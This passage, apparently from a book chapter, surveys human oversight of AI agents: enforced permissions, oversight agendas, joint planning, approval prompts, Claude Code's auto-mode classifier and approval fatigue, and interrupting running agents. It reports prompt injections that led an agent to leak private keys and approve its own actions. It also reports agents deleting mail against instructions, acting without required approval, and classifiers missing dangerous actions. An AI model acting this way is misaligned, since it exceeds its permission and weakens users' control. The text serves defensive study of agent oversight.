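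A harness can help preserve the user's limits by storing them separately and adding them to every summary. With this method, Wang and colleagues retained over 90% of the constraints, and models then chose the compliant option in 93% to 96% of test questions. This is a large improvement, and the remaining failures may be acceptable for a rule about tone, but they are far too frequent for a rule against deleting mail. Giving the agent an account without permission to delete mail prevents those failures entirely.

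In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion while building a planning feature for spreadsheets. They first gave one agent instructions for both planning and execution, but it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was only supposed to plan. They then split the work between two agents and gave the planning agent no editing tools.

Limits on an agent have to be enforced where the agent cannot tamper with them. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI in 24 scenarios, some of which used prompt injection, meaning text in a web page or email that poses as instructions to the agent. None of the attacks succeeded with the normal safeguards on. With the safeguards off, prompt injections led the agent to copy out private keys, search the user's email for login codes and, in one case, log into its own control page and approve its own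 actions. The test was small and the developers designed the scenarios themselves, but the last case shows why permission settings should not be on a page the agent can open.

Enforced limits are crude because they cover only what software can check. A mail server can check the address on a message, but only an instruction can cover whether the message is tactful or gives away a negotiating position. An enforced limit can also be a nuisance when it blocks a legitimate action, such as a reply to a supplier who has written from a second address. It makes sense to enforce whatever software can check, especially where a mistake would be hard to reverse, and to use instructions for the rest.

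### The argument for anticipatory oversight

Baum, Kiener, Langer and Laux make a general case for control in advance in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They imagine an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. Reviewing every action would take up the time she hoped to save by delegating, while reviewing only overall patterns would reveal a harm after it had happened. The agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week most of the declined requests come from students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She is committed to mentoring them and would object to this pattern, but she could not have noticed it from any single refusal.

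Managers have long faced a similar problem with human staff, and they solve it by setting goals beforehand and assessing results afterwards. Baum and colleagues argue that this works because employees learn much of what matters from training and coworkers, and managers can ask them whether they have understood. Managers can't count on either with an AI agent, so the group leader has to write down commitments that an experienced secretary would know without being told.

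Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a normative agenda. It states the purposes of the delegation, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh when no rule settles a case, and the triggers for referring a matter back to a person. The agenda need not be complete, since nobody can list every relevant commitment in advance, but changing it must change the agent's behaviour. This is how Baum and colleagues apply the tracking condition to a user's long-term plans and values.

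The group leader improves the agenda through a repeated cycle of specification, action and inspection. She first writes the agenda and may test it in simulated runs. The agent then works within it. Afterwards, she compares the record of what the agent did with the agenda. This can reveal an unstated commitment, such as giving students priority over journalists, or a conflict that she had left the agent to settle. People affected by the agent's decisions may also raise objections. She then revises the agenda. Some rounds last a single session, while others coincide with a change in her job.

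However, inspection is also a review of patterns after the fact, so a rule added in the second week does not help the students whom the agent turned away in the first. The argument is therefore strongest for harms that start small or reversible and grow through repetition. If a harm is serious the first time it occurs, the initial agenda has to contain the right limit or the agent has to stop and ask. Baum and colleagues accept that intervention during the run is still necessary, and the triggers in the agenda determine when it happens.

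They distinguish four ways in which the cycle can fail. The examples in the table apply these to the email assistant.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda omits something or states it badly | The user never mentions mail from the tax office | The user |
| Translation | The system cannot put the agenda into a form that the agent can use | The settings offer only "all mail" or "no mail", so a rule about one supplier has nowhere to go | The provider |
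| Compliance | The agent does not keep to the agenda during the run | Compaction drops "delete nothing", and the agent deletes messages | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the record with the agenda, or the record does not allow it | The log says "40 messages processed" | The user if they neglected to look, the provider if the log is useless |

One objection is that two users may write equally careful agendas, but by luck only one covers the case that arises. Baum and colleagues reply that their approach moves luck from the agent's individual actions to the agenda but does not remove it. Both users must explain any harm that their role required them to guard against, whether or not they were at fault. Luck can then affect whether a user can justify the agenda or offer an excuse, such as a gap that nobody could have foreseen, or is otherwise open to blame. This establishes who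 must explain the harm, but it does not make the unlucky user's agent any safer.

The other objection is that written agendas and scheduled inspections may create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues concede that people can turn both into a ritual and that their approach doesn't prevent this. They reply that it at least makes the illusion detectable. An agenda that includes reasons looks different from a compliance checklist, people doing a real inspection examine how actions add up instead of just filing them, and the user has to answer for the outcome even if the paperwork is in order. This reply is only half convincing, because somebody has to look for these differences, and people who benefit from the ritual have little reason to. A more direct check is to apply the on-and-off test for false controls to a single rule of the agenda.

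Baum and colleagues also admit that the cycle takes regular time and attention, and that a user without support will fail at it even if the software is sound. They conclude that organisations should postpone a high-risk use if current systems cannot meet the requirements for it. Their account is philosophical and does not establish how well people specify and check an agent's work in advance. Experiments on joint planning provide some evidence about this.

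### Planning together with the agent

In joint planning, the agent drafts a list of steps, the user edits it, and the run begins only when the user accepts it. In Magentic-UI, the lead model asks a question if the task seems unclear, then writes a plan in ordinary language. The user can change the steps directly or ask for changes in a message. If the lead model later judges the plan no longer works, it drafts a new one for the user to accept.

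Editing the plan lets users add what they know about a task. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a request to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The request is clear, but the agent might still reasonably plan to search Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The agent completed 30.3% of them alone and 51.9% with a simulated user, which was a language model given a human-written plan for each task. The simulated user reviewed plans, helped when the agent got stuck, and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. The gain shows that a well-informed helper is useful, but not how much of the benefit came from planning or whether real people would achieve it.

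In one study, 12 people used Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare ticket prices, all at the same time. Participants often edited the plans, usually to add personal preferences. Four remarked that the agent followed its plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it had ignored their changes. The system's developers also often found that the agent did more within a step than the step's description covered. An accepted plan is therefore mostly a written limit that the agent may exceed, even though the plan looks binding.

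*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured accuracy in a larger experiment, in which 248 people completed six everyday tasks with a GPT-3.5-turbo agent in a simulated environment. About half the participants could edit the agent's plan, and the rest had to use it as it was. In each group, about half could correct the agent during execution. Three of the draft plans were flawed and three were correct. The table shows how often the outcome was right.

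| Task | Draft plan | Automatic execution, fixed plan | Automatic execution, editable plan | Supervised execution, fixed plan | Supervised execution, editable plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
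| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing the draft plans had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in only two tasks. It raised accuracy in the currency exchange task, where the draft had put two transactions into one step although the software could perform only one action per step. It lowered accuracy in the alarm task, where the draft had been correct. On average, editing slightly lowered the quality of the plans.

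Being able to edit a plan also did not make people better at judging whether to trust it. After the planning stage, He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. When the draft was correct, 75% to 97% judged this rightly, depending on the task and group, but only 3% to 27% did when the draft was flawed, because most people trusted plans that looked orderly and complete. Participants who could edit were less confident in the plans than those who could not, and reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

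Even when the plan had the top quality rating, the outcome was correct only about two thirds of the time. On the trip to Japan, for instance, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request.

GPT-3.5-turbo is far behind current models, and the rule of one action per step was specific to the experiment. Better models probably write fewer flawed plans, so users would have less to fix and be more likely to make a good plan worse. But the participants were also working from task descriptions supplied by He and colleagues rather than on their own tasks, so they had little private knowledge to add. People who edited plans in Magentic-UI mostly added preferences that no model could have worked out alone. Letting users add such preferences is a better reason for joint planning than hoping they will catch the agent's mistakes.

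A 2026 experiment by Kumar and colleagues, using a newer model, fits this view. Twenty-four people built spreadsheets with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, once with a planning mode and once without. In planning mode, the agent asked questions about the task, could read but not change the workbook, and presented a plan of at most seven steps. Users could edit the plan and run only part of it before deciding whether to continue. They preferred planning mode and refined the results less afterwards, but the finished spreadsheets did not differ notably. Planning evidently led the user and agent to exchange information earlier. For a spreadsheet, that is a convenience, since the user can fix the result anyway. It may be worth more for an agent that sends mail, because a correction after sending comes too late, but this study did not test such a task.

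Long plans remain a problem because each added step takes more effort to check. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a prototype in which users can edit individual steps, comment on one part of a plan or restructure it at a high level. Knowing which errors to look for also helps. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses plans with four kinds of planted error: a missing step, a needless step, a wrong step and steps in the wrong order. For example, a plan for the inbox might cancel Thursday's meeting before the supplier has agreed to a new time. A user can see that these steps are in the wrong order without knowing anything about language models.

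### One harm prevented and one missed

Suppose the user corrects the order of the steps and accepts the plan. The assistant may archive newsletters and must agree a new time with the supplier. A standing rule forbids it to delete anything, and the mail account also prevents it from deleting messages. The assistant can write only to the supplier, send at most five messages and work until six o'clock. It must return to the user if the supplier has no time next week.

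The inbox is so full that the harness compacts the session into a summary, which describes the task as cleaning up promotional mail but omits the standing rule. The model then requests to delete ten messages, including a receipt the user needs for a warranty claim. The mail account still rejects the request because the permission does not depend on what remains in the model's context.

The supplier writes that Wednesday at two is fine and asks the user to confirm that the new prices apply from May. The assistant replies that Wednesday suits and confirms the prices. It has written to a permitted address, used one message out of five and finished before six. The condition for returning did not apply, because the supplier had time next week. But confirming the prices went beyond the plan, which said only "agree a new time with the supplier". The user had written no rule about prices because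 they were thinking about a meeting.

Baum and colleagues would call this a specification failure, and the user can add a rule for next time that the agent must return if the supplier raises anything except the time of the meeting. The mail server cannot distinguish a message about prices from one about the meeting time, so this rule would again depend on the model's judgement. The harness could instead hold every outgoing message until the user has read it, which would take little effort because the agent can send at most five.

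## Asking for approval before an action

An approval step would have given the user a chance to stop the message that confirmed the supplier's new prices. It is easier to judge a specific action with all its details than to foresee it when writing the plan. But agents can produce many approval requests, and people soon stop reading them.

### From the proposed action to the executed one

The assistant's model returns text that names the send tool, the supplier's address and the wording of the reply. Because sending needs approval, the harness stores the request instead of executing it and shows the user a prompt. A good prompt gives the target (the supplier's address), the present state (the supplier has offered Wednesday at two and asked about prices), the proposed change (the full reply, which nobody can take back once it is sent) and the reason for the action. Code outside the model then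 sends the stored reply if the user approves, or cancels it and informs the model if the user refuses. Because the model takes no part in this step, it cannot send the reply by misreading a refusal.

The harness can fill in the target, current state and proposed change in an approval request from its own records. The reason for the action usually comes from the model, so it has the same weaknesses as any explanation a model gives of its own behavior.

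A refusal can be ambiguous. A user who refuses the reply may object to one sentence, or may not want the assistant to discuss prices at all. If the assistant treats the refusal as an objection to one sentence, it may put the same confirmation into the calendar invitation. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from coding agents. They recommend that tools let users specify whether they are refusing a single action or ruling out a whole approach.

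Approval is of little use if the action shown to the user differs from the one the harness executes. This can happen if the approval prompt shows the agent's paraphrase of the request, or if the agent changes the recipient after the user has agreed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that the prompt show the actual tool, file and recipient from a trusted record, and that the harness check again if any of these change after the review.

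Even an exact match can mislead if the prompt shows a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it also authorises any code hidden in the script. Of the paper's 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 31 involved uninformative prompts of this kind.

The approval step also fails if the model decides when to ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. Her instruction was only text in the model's context. Even a product setting did not always ensure that an agent asked first in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), which examined five commercial agents in May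 and June 2026. Claude created an email draft without asking the researchers, although they had selected "Needs approval". The browser's log contained a label that exempted the request from approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

An unsent draft does little harm, and Anthropic may have changed this behaviour since. But a user who relies on such a setting cannot tell which actions they will be shown. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn off these automatic decisions other than revoking access to the tool.

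### Which actions should need approval

A harness can use several rules to decide which actions to hold.

| What triggers a request | In the inbox example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | The user approves the archiving of each newsletter | Few people read the fortieth request as carefully as the first |
| The class of action | All sending and deleting needs approval | A thank-you note gets the same treatment as a commitment on prices |
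| Estimated risk | A second model judges that confirming prices goes beyond the task | The estimate can be wrong, and the user never sees what the model let through |
| Irreversibility | Sending needs approval, but archiving does not | A reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it, for instance if a tax deadline passes |
| The agent's own uncertainty | The assistant asks which of two suppliers the user means | A confident mistake triggers no request |

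Yan compared three of these rules in an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the task, and the other seven went beyond it, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. For another group, a model had approved eight of the necessary actions and left the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task, for participants to decide. The last group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

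| | Every action | Model's selection | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved about two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Their group blocked significantly less than the group that saw every action, but its difference from the group for which the model selected the actions to show could be due to chance. Some participants in the group also joined later and were not randomly assigned.

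Some of the excessive actions may have been welcome. In the group that saw everything, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. The blocking rates therefore measure how well people kept the assistant to its task, and only partly how well they prevented harm.

Rules for classes of action also require software that can identify each tool's class. In a separate test, Yan had a language model classify tools by their descriptions and simulated a "never" rule for each class. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered.

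The same test shows why a model's confidence is a poor trigger for approval requests. When the model repeatedly classified ten difficult tools, its action labels for five of them changed between runs. Yet only 3 of the 120 tools in the full set fell below the confidence threshold for asking the user. Hossain and colleagues use a more dependable signal. Their monitoring software returns "unknown" if its record of how a file came about is incomplete. They suggest referring such cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

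One advantage of using irreversibility to decide when to ask for approval is that software can often determine it from the operation itself. A mail server, for example, can check whether it can restore a message. Salerno and colleagues recommend also making reversibility clearer to users. In practice, designers combine rules, and Claude Code is a well-documented example.

### Claude Code's auto mode

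Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention after many requests.

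A high acceptance rate does not prove fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some things carefully, but they may reject a plan just because they prefer another. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts, which is better evidence that users found the requests a burden.

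Auto mode replaces most of these requests with automatic decisions. Read-only tools run without a check, as do actions covered by the user's own narrow permission rules. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead unchecked, because users can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions. All other actions go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block them.

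The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's comments or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, and keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching it. A fast first stage gives only a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic reports these error rates:

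| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure rests on only 52 cases. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, an instruction to "clean up" a piece of work does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

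When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent normally receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. The harness prompts the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most other Claude apps on those plans.

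Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much less favourable result. In a test of 128 ambiguous scenarios about running software infrastructure, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because the report is second-hand and the test was built around unclear cases. According to the report, many risky changes bypassed the classifier because the agent made them by editing project files. An edit to a deployment script, for example, is no longer easy to reverse once something runs the script.

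### How often people catch a harmful request

Anthropic also tested human reviewers. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have missed 110.

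The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is more direct evidence of approval fatigue than the acceptance rates are. However, the testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own files at risk, and people protecting their own work may read requests more carefully. Anthropic also has an interest in the comparison because auto mode is its product.

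Hossain and colleagues independently tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv, a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing where the file came from. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, with one of four kinds of prompt.

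| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact inputs, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

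Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per prompt the estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 more. People took about twice as long with the most informative prompts as with the short description, and found them more demanding. When the harm depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two designs.

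For the reply to the supplier, this kind of prompt would repeat the user's instruction to agree a new time and show below it that the reply also accepts new prices from May. The user could then see the mismatch without working it out from the correspondence.

Reviewers caught 13.6% of harmful requests in Anthropic's test, about 60% in Yan's when they saw every action, and between 45% and 76% in this one, depending on the prompt. These figures are not directly comparable because the experiments used different tasks and ideas of harm. The two independent experiments were also short and contained many harmful requests, so people who meet a harmful request once in several hundred will probably catch fewer.

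### What a filter can add

Filtering requests can help if it leaves people with fewer to read and they read those better. An illustrative calculation shows how large the effect could be. If f is the share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer and r is the share of those that the reviewer notices and refuses, then

share of harmful actions caught = f × r.

Suppose the harness shows the reviewer every action and the reviewer notices 30% of the harmful ones. Then f = 1 and r = 0.30, so the share caught is 30%. Suppose instead that a filter flags 95% of harmful actions and the reviewer, who has far fewer requests to read, notices 90% of those. The share caught rises to 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

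All these rates are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that a refusal always stops the action, that actions the filter doesn't flag run without review, and that r is the share of harmful flagged actions the reviewer notices. If the filter catches mainly obvious dangers, r is a poor guide to how often the reviewer would notice subtle ones. Filtering stops more harmful actions than showing the reviewer everything if the reviewer notices more than 0.30 / 0.95, or about 32%, of the harmful actions the filter flags.

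The number of requests depends mostly on false alarms. If two of 1,000 actions are harmful, a filter that wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones produces about six requests in total. At the 8.5% rate of auto mode's first stage, there would be about 87.

Most of the estimated gain depends on the assumption that attention rises from 30% to 90%, and the available evidence for it is weak. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged every excessive action and cut the requests from 18 to 10, but participants who saw the shorter list blocked slightly fewer excessive actions than those who saw every request. The sessions averaged only about 11 minutes, so participants may not have had time to tire. Even so, shortening the list does not by itself make people better at judging the requests on it. With the best prompt from the invoice experiment, r would be about 76%, and a filter that flags 95% would bring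 the share caught to 72%.

### Single requests and batches

A harness can also reduce interruptions by grouping actions. For example, the user might see one list of 40 senders instead of 40 separate requests to archive newsletters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this kind of batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. A list can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in single requests, as when the research-group leader's agent turned away mostly students. But the user can also easily approve archiving a letter from the tax office along with 39 newsletters, so they should be able to remove single items before approving the rest.

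If the user must approve a batch before any of it happens, the actions cannot depend on one another's results. An assistant can queue forty messages for archiving, but it cannot write a calendar invitation that depends on a supplier's answer until the supplier has replied. When later steps depend on earlier results, the agent has to carry out some steps first and let the user check them at intervals.

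Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied how often such checks should occur. They observed that people who find an error usually trace it back through the agent's steps, correct it and have the agent redo everything that followed. Frequent checks waste time on correct work, while rare checks leave more to redo. In a simplified version of this trade-off, a check takes c seconds, a step takes s seconds, and each step goes wrong with a small probability p. If the user checks every k steps, the extra time per step is roughly

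c/k + p × s × (k + 1)/2,

which is lowest when k is about √(2c / (p × s)). With 30 seconds per check, 20 seconds per step and an error in 2% of steps, the user should check about every 12 steps.

Zhou and colleagues built a more detailed model and tested its schedule with 48 people. Intermediate checks reduced task time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. These results concern errors that the agent can fix by repeating some steps. If the assistant has already sent a message confirming the wrong prices, a check three steps later comes too late, so that kind of message needs its own approval before the harness sends it.

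### The case for friction and the users who switch it off

Mitchell and colleagues argue for making some approvals deliberately harder. They say that routine decisions encourage quick, habitual judgement and that people do not easily switch to careful thought mid-task. An interface can prompt that switch by having reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state what assumption their approval depends on. Organisations can also plant known errors among the agent's outputs and give reviewers who miss one a rest break.

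Some experimental evidence supports interrupting people. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that more people noticed a compromised agent when an alert stopped their work than when they had seen only a notice at the start, though most still missed it. They conclude that warnings should interrupt people and make it easy to verify what is wrong. The study did not measure whether people would have refused an action.

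The main objection is that users turn off controls that interrupt them too often. Mitchell and colleagues themselves cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatic approval. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent requests and an automatic reviewer they can barely see or control.

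A stricter prompt can therefore reduce protection overall. If it catches 76% of harmful actions but 40% of users switch it off, it catches about 46% across all users, less than a prompt that catches 55% and stays on for everyone. An organisation can stop its staff from switching requests off, but it cannot make them read each one. A stricter prompt is easier to justify where requests are rare and mistakes are serious, as with an assistant that is allowed to send at most five messages.

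Some products try to reduce interruptions by turning past approvals into permanent permission. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because the user may be approving out of habit or fatigue. A user who has approved ten replies to the supplier without reading them has not decided that the assistant may send whatever it writes. If the harness then offers "always allow", it should at least show what the permission would cover and when it would expire.

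## Watching, interrupting and taking over from a running agent

A user who has given an agent permission to send mail can still step in while it works. To do so, they have to notice that something is wrong, understand what the agent is doing, decide what it should do instead, send the correction and confirm that it worked. The agent usually keeps acting in the meantime, so a delay at any stage can add to the damage.

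Suppose an assistant completes one action every five seconds and has begun to archive invoices along with the newsletters. The user notices after 40 seconds, takes 30 seconds to see what has gone wrong, 10 to decide what to do and 15 to type a correction, which the harness delivers 5 seconds later. The number of actions the assistant completes before the correction arrives is

actions = (t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_send + t_deliver) / time per action,

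or 100 / 5 = 20. If the correction fails and the user needs another 20 seconds to realise it, the assistant completes four more.

A user who pauses the agent as soon as something looks odd can think while it is stopped. If the user takes 40 seconds to notice and the pause takes effect within 5 seconds, an agent that takes one action every 5 seconds completes only (40 + 5) / 5 = 9 actions. Noticing accounts for most of that delay, and a pause button cannot shorten it.

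Users may have little time to notice anything. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code (the time the agent works before it stops) lasts around 45 seconds. The user in the example would pause a turn of that length just as it finished. By early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, which leaves plenty of time to step in but also a lot to watch.

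### Noticing and understanding a mistake

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Most used agents daily, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent work. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had split their work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. Some developers noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. A long run can reveal an agent that is stuck in a loop, but this sign would miss an agent that quickly archives the wrong emails.

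Someone who has not been following a run lacks situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding the relevant state of the system and its surroundings, and has to reconstruct that state from the agent's log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once in the web agent Magentic-UI. They found its log, which shows the plan, every action, summaries and screenshots, long and repetitive.

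Participants also missed small but important errors. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log showed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people who used it to check finished tasks found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who wrongly accepted an answer in these studies often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only 12 participants, but Hong and Roth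 found a similar pattern with explanations.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that tested whether people look harder when nothing seems wrong. Each of 36 participants received six Python programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects.

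| When the silent defect came | Defects fixed |
|---|---|
| In the first round of three tasks | 10 of 36 |
| In the second round, after participants saw their first results | 18 of 35 |
| Directly after a visible failure | 12 of 24 |
| After a visible failure and then one correct task | 1 of 11 |

For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing when they fixed the defect (62%, compared with 43% when they missed it), so a supervisor who seems idle may be reading carefully.

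The last two rows of the table are weak evidence that a visible failure makes people alert and that a single success relaxes them again. The rows are based on 18 people, and an earlier visible failure made practically no difference when Dissanayake and colleagues compared all the tasks together. The participants were also checking code that the agent had already finished. Someone watching a live run has less time and sees only part of the result, so they may well do worse.

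### Pausing, redirecting and taking over

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) identified six design patterns in the controls that 22 agent systems offered their users. The systems came from research papers, product releases and open-source projects. Each had to be publicly available and interactive, work in several steps, and call tools or carry out actions.

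| Pattern | What it gives the user | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step record of the run | Too little detail hides errors and too much overwhelms; the stated reasons may not be the real ones |
| Control transfer | A way to interrupt the agent or take over its work | Someone has to settle what happens to actions in progress |
| Watch mode | A requirement to supervise directly on sensitive sites | The user may be present but inattentive |
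| Custom rules | A say in how the agent acts and when it asks | The agent may misapply an ambiguous rule |
| Editable memory | A way to correct what the agent has stored about the user | Developers may bury the option in a settings menu |
| Visible sandbox | A view of the isolated environment that confines the agent | Few systems show whether the isolation still works |

The list shows which controls designers have built, but not how well people use them. Feng and colleagues compare watch mode to the rule that drivers of a partly automated Tesla must keep their hands on the wheel, which does not ensure that they look at the road.

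The second pattern matters most to a user who has noticed a mistake. A pause holds the run so that it can continue later, and a harness can do this most easily between two steps of the agent's loop. If the user pauses the run while the model is writing, the harness can discard the unfinished text. If a tool is already running, its action may still go through, as when a mail server finishes sending a message. Feng and colleagues point out that designers have to choose whether an interrupted agent stops at once or completes the current step, and how to roll back what it has just done. Stopping at once is better for a batch of deletions, but the agent should finish the step if stopping would leave a meeting partly rescheduled.

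Redirecting an agent means sending it a new instruction while keeping its work so far. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes two makeshift methods in existing software. One inserts a new user message, and the other discards the model's reasoning and starts again. Inserting a message keeps useful work but also leaves any mistaken assumption in the model's context, where it can influence the next step.

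In a takeover, the user does part of the task directly. Magentic-UI, for example, lets the user operate the agent's browser at any point. This suits steps that are quicker to do than to explain, such as choosing a seat on a theatre plan. When the user hands control back, the harness has to add what changed to the model's context. Otherwise, if the user has moved a meeting from Thursday, an assistant may act as though it is still on Thursday and move it again.

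### Whether the agent follows a correction

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed could not reliably redirect an agent during a run. One said that giving the agent the right context did not get it back on track, and described having to "stop it and then update my prompt and restart all over again". Restarting clears the model's context but does not undo changes to the mailbox. If the assistant has already archived 20 invoices, they will still be in the archive when the new run begins.

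Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, measured how well agents cope with corrections on 165 web tasks, such as shopping or finding something on a map. Each agent began with an incomplete or incorrect request. About 60% of the way through, it received a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. The test counted a task as successful only if the agent met the final request. The main measure was

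SR(k) = (tasks completed within k actions after the correction) / (all tasks).

When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models, completing 91 tasks (55%). Without the message, it would have met the final request in only 22. The weakest model, Mistral-Large-3, completed 36 with the message. Most successes came within about ten actions of the correction, so a user who sees no improvement by then probably gains little by waiting.

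Interruption may not have caused all of these failures, because the agents might have failed some of the tasks even with complete instructions from the start. The comparison runs cannot rule this out, since the agents in them never received the missing information. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But corrections rarely did harm. Depending on the model, only one to five of the tasks with an added requirement succeeded without the message and failed with it.

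#### Response steerability

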